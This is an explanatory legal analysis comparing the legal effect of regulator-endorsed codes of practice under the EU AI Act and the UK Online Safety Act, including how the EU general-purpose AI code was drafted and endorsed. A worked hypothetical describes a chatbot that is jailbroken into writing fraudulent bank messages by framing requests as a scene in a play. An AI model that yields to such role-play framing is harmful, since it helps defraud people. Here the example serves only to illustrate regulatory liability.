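# Regulator-endorsed codes of practice and the presumption of compliance for AI developers

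## What is a code of practice, and how can following one count as compliance?

A code of practice is a set of detailed measures, written or endorsed by a regulator, that a company may follow to meet broader legal duties. Britain has used such codes in workplace safety since the 1970s. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the "EU code"), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, lists measures for companies that develop large AI models. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, issues codes for online services under the Online Safety Act 2023. In both cases, companies apply the measures themselves and keep records, and the regulator may check afterwards rather than approving each product before release.

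The benefit of following a code depends on the legal effect the legislature has given it. The Online Safety Act treats a provider that takes the measures in Ofcom's codes as complying with the matching duties, while the EU code has a weaker effect.

### Why broad duties need detail

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Online Safety Act requires online services to take proportionate measures against illegal content. An engineer cannot work out from either requirement how many tests to run or what failure rate is tolerable. The regulator also cannot know how much testing will suffice for a model that nobody has built yet. Legislators accept this vagueness because a precise rule would soon be out of date.

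*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that the AI Act's obligations describe outcomes and processes rather than designs. It argues that without a shared method, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would have to judge evidence they could hardly compare between companies.

A government could deal with this by having someone approve each company's safety plan before release. EU product law already takes this approach for some goods. A "notified body", an independent assessor designated by a member state, examines the product before it goes on sale. The company learns early whether its plan is acceptable. But approval is slow, requires examiners who understand the technology about as well as the developer does, and would have to be repeated for a model that changes every few weeks.

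Under self-certification, a company doesn't have to wait for the regulator to review its plan. It judges the plan itself and declares itself compliant. But it also sets its own standard, and the regulator may not learn that the standard was too low until someone has been harmed.

A code of practice falls between these. The company still assesses itself, but against measures that a regulator has written or endorsed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, contains a similar arrangement. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessor if they apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or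 Commission specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### The two laws and their regulators

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, banning some practices and placing heavier duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring among these uses. The EU's two legislative bodies, the Council and the Parliament, added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which underlie products such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. All providers of these models have some duties under Article 53. Providers of the most capable ones, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have further duties under Article 55.

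The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. According to the Commission, the Office can evaluate models, request information and measures from providers, and apply sanctions. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

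The *Online Safety Act 2023*, which became law on 26 October 2023, aims to make regulated internet services safer for people in the UK. It covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where one person can encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared. It applies to AI developers only through services of these kinds. Ofcom, which also regulates broadcasting and telecoms, enforces the Act. HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025) explains that secondary legislation and codes supplement the Act's statutory duties, the first of which, on illegal harms, began in March 2025. Section 41 requires Ofcom to issue codes recommending measures on terrorism content and child sexual exploitation, among other subjects. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, as Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023* notes, which is higher than the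 EU's.

### Four legal effects, from strongest to weakest

A code has its strongest effect under a deeming rule, where the law treats a company as complying once it has taken the listed measures. Section 49 of the Online Safety Act is one such rule. It applies to each duty separately, so Ofcom mapped each recommended measure in its draft codes on illegal harms to the duty it serves. EU law uses deeming rules too. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in a separate EU law on digital products counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

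A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because the authority assumes that the company complies but may prove otherwise. Harmonised standards have this effect in EU law, where it is called a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, with public authorities having to disprove conformity. Bisconti and Galisai add that a provider must still comply with the law, and that the standard only spares it from defending its own approach point by point.

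A law can reverse the burden of proof for companies that depart from the code. The model is section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which governs workplace safety in Britain. Under section 16, the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), may approve a code, including one drafted by somebody else, after consulting other public bodies and obtaining a minister's consent. Ignoring an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors in a criminal case prove that an employer failed to observe a relevant provision of the code, the court must take the matter that the provision addresses as proved, unless it is satisfied that the employer complied with the law in some other way.

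Section 17 contains no matching rule for employers who did follow the code. HSE goes further than the wording of the section in its published explanation, where it assures those who follow the code that they "will be doing enough to comply with the law" on the specific matters the code addresses.

At its weakest, following a code is only evidence of compliance, which a company may cite and the regulator weighs with everything else. In July 2026, the EU legislature described the effect of the AI Act's codes of practice as close to this, writing in a recital that they have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", though providers may rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

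### One company under four rules

Suppose a company called Corvane runs a chatbot, and a law requires it to take proportionate measures to stop the chatbot from helping users commit fraud. The code lists three measures: test the chatbot against a set of fraud scenarios before release, block requests that a filter flags, and review user complaints within two days. Corvane does all of this and keeps records. Six months later, a gang discovers that the chatbot will write convincing bank messages if they frame the request as a scene in a play. Several hundred people lose their savings, and the regulator brings a case, arguing that Corvane should have tested for role-play.

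Under a deeming rule, the dispute is about whether Corvane took the three measures. If its records prove that it did, the regulator loses, even if it can show that a role-play test would have taken a day and prevented the fraud. Because the code didn't require that test, the regulator's remedy is to amend the code, which may protect people in future but doesn't help those already defrauded.

If the code creates a presumption, Corvane again begins by showing that it followed the measures. The regulator may then try to prove that the measures fell short of what the law requires, but Corvane wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. The regulator might bring evidence that fraud investigators had known of the role-play trick for a year and that any competent tester would have tried it. The losses alone would probably not be enough, because the duty is to take proportionate measures, not to prevent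 every fraud.

A rule copied from section 17 has no effect in this case, because Corvane observed the code and so the burden of proof is never reversed. The regulator, as prosecutor, must prove the offence in the ordinary way. Under the real 1974 Act that can be quite easy. Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability* explains that, for an employer's general duties under sections 2 and 3, prosecutors had only to prove a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work, without identifying specific breaches. Under section 40, the employer must then prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. An employer in Corvane's position would use the approved code to make out that defence. Some duties allow no such defence. HSE's enforcement guidance treats "shall" in a statutory provision as imposing an absolute obligation, so a defendant cannot plead that compliance was difficult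 or even impossible.

If following the code counts only as evidence of compliance, Corvane submits its test results and complaint logs and argues that they show its measures were proportionate. The regulator can accept that Corvane did everything in the code and still find a breach, without first having to rebut a presumption. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof under the general law. Corvane therefore bears much of the risk that the code has a gap, whereas a deeming rule would have placed that risk on the public.

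The rules also differ in how they treat a company that uses its own approach instead of the code's. Suppose Corvane had skipped the listed fraud scenarios and used its own testing method.

| Legal effect of the code | Corvane's position after using its own method |
|---|---|
| Deeming rule | Corvane loses automatic compliance for that duty. The regulator assesses the method on its merits. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The presumption no longer covers testing. Corvane must show from its own documentation that the method meets the legal requirement. |
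| Reversed burden of proof | Once the prosecutor proves the departure, the court takes the point as proved against Corvane unless it is satisfied that the method met the duty. |
| Mere evidence | Corvane presents evidence about its own method instead of the code's. Under the AI Act, a provider in this position must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. |

Only the reversed burden of proof makes departing from the code count against the company in itself. Section 17 can therefore put strong pressure on employers to follow approved codes, even though it gives little formal protection to those who do.

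### Harmonised standards, and the gap for general-purpose models

A harmonised standard begins with a Commission request that identifies the legal provisions the standard should support. Three recognised bodies write such standards, and two of them, CEN and CENELEC, handle those for the AI Act through a joint committee of experts, JTC 21. National delegations supervise the drafting. An annex maps each requirement in the standard to a provision of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine that mapping before the national standards bodies vote. The Commission then reviews the published text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Bisconti and Galisai stress that the legal effect comes from this citation, not the standard itself. Under Article 40(1), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the presumption applies only "to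 the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

Article 40(1) names general-purpose AI models alongside high-risk systems, so a developer such as OpenAI or Google could in principle gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, but none exists for these models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission has not requested one and points providers to the EU code instead. Under Article 41, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, "common specifications" adopted by the Commission would also create the presumption, including for general-purpose models, so the Commission's FAQ slightly overstates the case when it calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". A code of practice is neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification.

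The standards for high-risk systems suggest how long the gap could last. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU legislature postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

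Part of the difficulty is technical. A standard needs tests that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, and Bisconti and Galisai list several reasons this is hard with AI. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance, and developers update their models often. Because identical outputs are unrealistic, they propose that standards treat a result as repeatable if the measured property stays stable under controlled variation. That seems workable for an error rate, but it is harder to see how it would apply to a systemic risk that has never materialised.

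In October 2026, the Commission proposed a faster procedure with firmer deadlines, common specifications as a fallback, and interim documents that companies could use to support conformity while a full standard is being prepared. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission expects these changes to cut the average development time from six years to four. The Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted them. Even at four years, a standard for general-purpose models that the Commission requested in December 2026 would arrive around the end of 2030.

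## Who writes these codes, and who endorses them?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU code at the AI Office's invitation. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives then endorsed it. Ofcom writes its own codes, but it must send each one to a minister and then to Parliament, where either House can reject it.

### How codes entered the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models and no codes of practice. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council and the Parliament both proposed such rules, but neither proposed codes. The Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems through later Commission acts. The Parliament wanted the law itself to include specific requirements for "foundation models", an earlier name for much the same technology.

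The idea of codes apparently came from Italy, France and Germany. In November 2023, they opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in an informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could add them if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches. The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach" with heavier rules for some models.

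The Council, the Parliament and the Commission settled the final text in closed negotiations that left no public record, so the link between this paper and the Act's provisions on codes is an inference. The inference is plausible because codes appeared in the text only during those negotiations. But the three governments got only part of what they wanted, since the Act also includes statutory duties, fines and a stricter tier for models with systemic risk. "Mandatory self-regulation" remains only in the rule that nobody has to sign a code, but a provider that doesn't follow one must show alternative adequate means of compliance.

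### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first code, nine months after the law entered into force. It left the method largely to the AI Office, which on 30 July 2024 opened a public consultation and invited people to join the drafting. The consultation drew 427 submissions before it closed on 18 September, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September. To take part, companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to, civil society groups had to have a presence there, and academics needed only relevant expertise.

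The AI Office divided the work among four groups. One handled transparency and copyright, and the others handled the identification of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal risk management. The Office appointed 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs to lead the groups, read the submissions and write the text. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and universities in Montréal and Ottawa.

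The chairs had more freedom than leaders of standards committees, who must seek consensus. The chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and on some points they did.

They published a first draft of 36 pages in November 2024 and a second of 66 pages five weeks later. The third was due in February 2025 but appeared on 11 March. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis written during the drafting, reports that the chairs delayed it to reflect participants' feedback and make the text legally robust. The AI Office then missed the May deadline. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* described an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies at the time. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

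The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as "separately authored". The AI Office planned to appoint one chair to coordinate all the drafting groups but never did, which probably explains why the chapters differ so much in style.

The AI Office wrote the consultation questions, gave the chairs legal advice and published the drafts. It also wrote the template for public summaries of training data in-house, although Article 56 of the Act, which governs these codes, lists the level of detail in those summaries among the issues a code should cover. Participants had one chance to comment on the template in writing. Every provider must use it, whether or not it has signed the code.

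### Complaints about influence and overreach

Model developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. From October 2024, the AI Office held separate workshops for them because, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they are the code's "main addressees". Other participants could comment on each draft in writing and ask the chairs for a meeting, but otherwise met the chairs in plenary sessions where only a few people could speak. Article 56(3) gives some support for treating developers differently, because it allows the AI Office to invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, academics and independent experts "may support the process".

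Critics alleged that developers had privileges beyond the workshops. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reported that leading US companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest.

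Some of the AI Act's negotiators were also unhappy with the drafts. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in March 2025 of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the law. The group included Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act.

Much of the dispute over content concerned fundamental rights. The drafters reasoned that a model's developer cannot know every use of it, so companies that build products on the model should answer for uses that infringe human rights. Civil society groups called this a "downgrading" of those rights. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU’s general-purpose AI code* explains that the final text is a compromise. It still omits fundamental rights from the systemic risks that developers must always assess, but it requires developers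 to identify other risks that might be systemic.

Taking part was also harder for smaller organisations. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some critics praised the process as inclusive but saw its speed, and the technical knowledge it demanded, as barriers. There were four rounds of written and oral feedback in about nine months, and a small charity usually can't assign policy staff to that full time as a large developer can.

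Developers complained that the drafts were too demanding. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

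Meta stood to gain from a lighter code, so its complaint alone is weak evidence. But the AI Office also had doubts about the scope of the second draft. It inserted a note to point out that the Act already defines "systemic risk" and to suggest that the drafters' treatment of the term might belong in Commission guidelines instead.

The evidence of privileged access is strong, since the Commission itself announced the workshops. It is harder to show how far that access changed the rules. The treatment of fundamental rights suited developers, but the drafters gave a reason for it that doesn't depend on lobbying. Meta's paper is some of the most direct evidence of pressure, but Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, so its lobbying apparently did not produce a code it was willing to sign.

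### The adequacy assessment and the fallback power

The chairs could not give the finished code legal effect. Under the Act as it then stood, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to assess whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their findings. They did so on 1 August 2025, the day before those duties began to apply.

CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* summarises the opinion in which the Commission found that the code "adequately covers" the duties. The Commission acknowledged that the code has no formal key performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate", but considered its reporting commitments good enough for now. The Commission also expects the AI Office to coordinate updates at least every two years.

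In July 2026 the EU legislature made the Commission alone responsible for assessing codes of practice, a task it had shared with the Board. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion (Council of the EU, 2026). The same amendment deleted a power to give a code "general validity" across the EU.

Under Article 56(9), the Commission could also impose "common rules" for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. It would do this through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts after a committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that such rules would cover all providers, including those that had refused to sign a code.

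This gave developers a reason to take part even if they disliked the idea of a code. If a developer stayed away from the workshops in the autumn of 2024 and the drafting succeeded, its competitors would have helped to shape the measures that the AI Office would treat as adequate. If the drafting failed, Commission officials might write binding rules, possibly stricter ones, without the workshops that gave developers direct access to the drafters. Staying away would help the developer only if the code failed and the Commission then did nothing. That was possible, because Article 56(9) says the Commission "may" act, but relying on it was a considerable risk.

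The fallback of imposing common rules gave developers little reason to sign the finished code. Once the AI Office and the Board had found the code adequate, the conditions for imposing those rules were no longer met, however many companies refused to sign.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments left this power in place. The Commission may reassess the code, and if it found that the code had become inadequate, it could arguably replace it with common rules. Article 56(9) doesn't expressly provide for this, and its wording seems meant for the first assessment.

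### How Ofcom makes and amends a code

When Ofcom drafts a code under section 41 of the Online Safety Act, it must consult the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) and people who represent providers, users, children and victims of the harms in question. It must also consult experts in fields such as human rights and emerging technology, and officials including the Information Commissioner and the Children's Commissioner. For codes on illegal content or fraudulent advertising, it must also consult experts in criminal law enforcement and national security. The section gives providers no special role in the drafting.

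Schedule 4 limits what Ofcom can put in the codes. It sets principles and objectives for them and restricts when Ofcom may recommend "proactive technology", such as software that scans for illegal content. The Secretary of State can revise the objectives by regulations, and so influence future codes before Ofcom drafts them.

Once Ofcom submits a draft, the Secretary of State must lay it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, unless they intend to order changes. Parliament cannot amend the draft, but either House can vote against it within 40 days, not counting longer recesses. If one does, Ofcom must prepare another draft. Otherwise, Ofcom must issue the code, even if neither House has held a vote, and it comes into force 21 days later.

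Section 44 limits the minister's power to order changes to a draft code. The minister may order changes to bring the draft into line with the UK's international obligations. For most codes, the only other grounds are "exceptional reasons" relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. For codes on terrorism and child sexual exploitation, reasons of national security or public safety are enough, and they need not be exceptional. The minister may never require Ofcom to include a particular measure.

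Ofcom must comply with an order, and the minister can send the draft back more than once. In most cases an order also makes the draft harder to pass, because both Houses must then vote in favour of it. The exception is an order made on national security or public safety grounds about a terrorism or child exploitation code, where the draft still passes unless either House objects. The minister must publish the order and the reasons for it, but may withhold either to protect national security, public safety or foreign relations. A minister who withholds the order must still publish a notice that it exists.

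Amendments go through the same stages. To close the role-play gap in the Corvane example, Ofcom would have to consult, submit the amendment to the minister, and then wait out the 40-day and 21-day periods. Those two periods alone take about two months, even if nobody objects. Section 48 lets Ofcom skip consultation and Parliament for minor amendments if the minister agrees, but a new testing measure would be hard to describe as minor.

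### Who answers for the text?

| | EU code | Ofcom codes |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the AI Office | Ofcom |
| National government | The AI Board helped assess the first code and now gives an opinion | The Secretary of State can order changes on limited grounds |
| Parliament | The European Parliament took part in consultations but had no vote | Either House can reject a draft |
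| Who gives it official status | The Commission, by publishing an adequacy assessment | Ofcom, by issuing the code after the parliamentary stage |
| If the draft fails | The Commission may impose common rules | Ofcom must prepare another draft |

One of the law professors who chaired the work on copyright has since argued that the EU process spread responsibility across several parties. The chairs wrote the text, the developers decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the Board decided whether to endorse it. Nobody controlled all three steps, and nobody held a formal vote. But signing and endorsement took only three weeks, and the professor infers that the text must already have respected the limits each side had set. If so, the document that bears the chairs' names was partly a negotiated settlement. The Commission nevertheless announced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice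 now available* (2025) that it had "received" a tool developed by independent experts.

The professor also sets out the main reply, which is that developers, independent experts, the Commission and the member states all supported the result, giving the code a fairly solid claim to legitimacy. The leading members of the European Parliament had complained in March, but they said the final text kept the core protections.

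That reply is persuasive on whether the code deserved to be adopted, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible for each provision. For example, the second draft contained key performance indicators, and the final code has none. Perhaps the chairs changed their minds, developers objected in a workshop, or the AI Office advised against the indicators. The public cannot easily find out, because the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. The number of participants also doesn't show how much support any provision had, because they never voted and the chairs sometimes overruled most of them.

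The professor's argument is weaker about the endorsement. The Commission chose to endorse the code when it could have found it inadequate and proposed its own rules. Since July 2026, it alone has been responsible for assessing whether the code is adequate. If the code proves too weak, the Commission can say that others wrote it, but it will have to explain why it kept treating the code as adequate.

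Responsibility is easier to trace in the UK. Ofcom writes and issues the code in its own name, and any order from the minister normally becomes public. Parliament's part is less clear, because a code can come into force simply if neither House objects. Who is responsible for a code matters more under the Online Safety Act than under the AI Act, because a provider that follows a weak Ofcom code has still complied with its legal duty.

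## Does following the EU code create a presumption of compliance?

No. A provider may use the EU code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but the Act does not require the AI Office to presume compliance. It reserves the presumption of conformity for other instruments, such as harmonised standards. The EU legislature confirmed this in July 2026. Until then there was some room for doubt, mainly because the Act mentions an "approved code of practice" without making clear who approves a code or how.

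### What Articles 53 and 55 provide

Article 53(1) requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55(1) also requires model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) set out, in almost identical words, how a provider can prove that it has met these duties.

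The current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives providers three ways to demonstrate compliance. They "may rely on codes of practice" to do so "until a harmonised standard is published". Compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. Providers that use neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

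A provider that follows a code may therefore use it to argue that it complies with the Act, but following the code does not shift the burden of proof. The Act does not specify how much weight the code should carry.

The rule on alternative means is badly drafted. It applies to providers that "do not adhere to an approved code of practice or do not comply with" a harmonised standard. Read literally, the "or" includes providers that follow the code but no standard. No standard exists for these models, so the rule would apply to every provider, and permission to rely on a code would be worthless. The rule makes sense only if it applies to providers that do neither. Recital 117, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, supports that reading. The version on ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, lets providers use alternative means if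 codes or standards are unavailable "or they choose not to rely on those".

A provider can rely on the code only for the duties it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial copy, shows that the transparency chapter covers the two documentation duties and the copyright chapter covers the duty to have a copyright policy. Neither covers the public summary of training content, which has a compulsory template from the AI Office. The copyright chapter's measures help a provider show that it has a policy, but they "do not affect compliance with Union law on copyright", so a signatory with an exemplary policy could still lose an infringement case.

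Providers can also rely on some chapters without the others. Article 56(7) lets a provider whose models pose no systemic risk adhere to the code only for the Article 53 duties. It doesn't mention the opposite choice, which xAI made when it signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission accepted the signature and said xAI would have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means.

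### The case for a presumption

The European Commission comes close to describing a presumption when it writes that signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code". Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stays closer to the Act, explaining that signatories can rely on an endorsed code to demonstrate compliance.

The best textual argument for a presumption rests on the word "alternative". If a provider outside the code must show "alternative adequate means", the code itself is presumably an adequate means. The Commission has also published a finding that the code covers the duties. A signatory that has proved it carried out every measure may therefore seem to have nothing left to demonstrate.

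A comparison with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives this argument some further support. Article 24(3) of that law lets a company use adherence to an approved code of conduct "as an element by which to demonstrate compliance". The AI Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, without the qualifier "as an element".

Signatories can use the code to show compliance, but that doesn't establish that the AI Office has to accept that they have complied unless it can prove otherwise. If the AI Office suspects that a signatory's evaluations missed a serious cybersecurity risk, it can ask why they were good enough for the model in question, and a poor answer counts against the signatory.

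The legislature created a presumption of compliance in the sentence directly after the one on codes, but only for providers that comply with harmonised standards. A court would normally assume that two different expressions in the same paragraph have different meanings. The Act also treats codes as a stopgap until there is a standard, which would be odd if both had the same effect. The law professor who helped to write the copyright chapter also rejects a presumption for codes, arguing that the authority must always assess compliance case by case.

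Opponents of a presumption can also cite the code's own objectives, but the contrast within Article 53(4) is the better argument. The objectives state that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) repeats this caveat. Evidence is conclusive if nobody may contradict it, which is roughly the effect of a deeming rule such as section 49 of the Online Safety Act. The caveat rules out a rule of that kind, but it is compatible with a rebuttable presumption, which the authority can overturn. The chairs who wrote the code also had no power to decide its legal effect.

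### How much recital 41 settles

The European Union's legislature stated in recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It gave this as the reason for removing the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act, a formal step it considered unnecessary because the codes have so little legal effect.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* correctly notes that recitals, which explain a law, have no binding force by themselves, though judges and regulators use them to interpret its articles. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from an article's wording. If Article 53(4) had granted a presumption to providers that follow codes, recital 41 could not have taken it away.

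Recital 41 also calls for caution because it is a later explanation of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 and left unchanged in 2026. It is therefore weaker evidence of what the legislators meant in 2024 than a recital from that year would have been. Recital 117 dates from 2024 and makes the same distinction as the articles. Providers can rely on codes "to demonstrate compliance" but receive a presumption only from a standard.

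Recital 41 still carries considerable weight because it matches the most natural reading of the articles. It also explains why the legislature removed the approval power, and that reason would be mistaken if codes did create a presumption. A provider arguing for a presumption in court would now have to overcome the wording of Article 53(4), the original recital and the stated purpose of the amendment.

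Recital 41 also appears to contain a mistake. It refers to providers relying on codes "pursuant to Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)", but Article 54 concerns the representatives that providers from outside the EU must appoint. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 54(2), which requires a provider to let its representative perform the tasks in its mandate. The legislature almost certainly meant Article 55(2), which lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on codes.

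The slip probably makes no practical difference. Read literally, the sentence omits reliance on the safety and security chapter, but Article 55(2) permits that reliance whether or not a recital mentions it. The statement that codes create no presumption is in a different sentence, which covers every code the Commission assesses under Article 56(6), so a provider could not use the wrong cross-reference to argue that the safety chapter creates a presumption.

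### What does "approved" mean?

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. Until July 2026, Article 56(6) contained two procedures that might have counted as approval. The AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could separately "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union" by implementing act.

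The wording favoured the implementing act, since the AI Act used the verb "approve" only for that procedure, including in Recital 117. The Commission once took this view too, saying in its questions and answers on the code that approval by implementing act would make adherence a means of demonstrating compliance.

The European Commission (2025) took a different position in guidelines published eight days after the final code. It wrote that providers could demonstrate compliance by adhering to a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate. Jones Day had also treated this assessment as the approval, writing that the two bodies might approve the code "via an adequacy decision" in August 2025. Deloitte instead expected the member states and the Commission to endorse the code formally by the end of that year.

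Whether approval required an implementing act mattered a great deal to signatories, because the Commission and the Board endorsed the EU code through adequacy assessments instead. If an implementing act was required, OpenAI and Google had signed an unapproved code and would have had to show alternative adequate means of compliance, as Meta had to after refusing to sign. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted providers to rely on a code and then also prove compliance another way.

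This time, the comparison with the privacy law supports the Commission. Under that law, a supervisory authority first approves a code of conduct, and the Commission may then give the approved code general validity by implementing act. The drafters of Article 56 seem to have borrowed this vocabulary and merged the two steps in one sentence. If so, an "approved" code under the AI Act was one that had passed the adequacy assessment, and general validity was optional.

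The 2026 amendment removed the competing procedure but left the confusing word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The European Commission's text of Article 53(4), as it stood when the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, still refers to "an approved code of practice". The same phrase appears in Article 55(2), both in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which uses the consolidated text of the same date, and in *Article 55*, a page on an independent AI Act site. The amended text of Article 56, reproduced in *Article 56*, no longer contains the word "approve".

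Read literally, the Act now exempts providers that adhere to an approved code from showing alternative means of compliance, but it has no procedure for approving a code. A court would probably resolve this by reading "approved" as "assessed as adequate". Recital 41 supports that reading, because it states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate pursuant to Article 56(6)".

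The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* gives some idea of how the Commission understands the change. It concerns a newer code, published in June 2026, on marking and labelling AI-generated material. The Commission says that a single assessment under the amended procedure "will produce the same legal effects", but that without any assessment, adherence would not have the same "legal and supervisory value".

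The AI Office and the Board assessed the EU code in 2025, under the procedure that applied before the amendment. The Commission is now responsible for assessments, but it would probably not have to repeat this one. Article 3(47), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires references to the AI Office to be read as references to the Commission, so in law the 2025 assessment already came from the Commission.

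### "General validity" and its deletion

The Act never defined "general validity", and at least three interpretations were possible. The Commission's early questions and answers pointed to the simplest, that an implementing act would activate the code so that providers could begin using it to demonstrate compliance. Under this interpretation, the adequacy assessment that the AI Office and the Board had to publish would have had almost no legal purpose, because it would have changed nothing for the companies it concerned.

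The professor who worked on the copyright chapter proposed a much stronger effect. On this interpretation, a code with general validity would have become the only way for any provider to demonstrate compliance, including providers that had refused to sign. The professor thought the Commission should give the code general validity only if the code had worked well in practice and nobody had found an adequate alternative.

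That would at least have given the phrase a purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. Article 53(4) expressly lets a provider that does not adhere to an approved code demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. Recital 117 likewise lets providers choose not to rely on a code, and makes no exception for one with general validity. If the legislature had wanted to make a voluntary code compulsory, it would presumably have said so in the article itself, as it did when it provided for compulsory "common rules" in case the drafting failed.

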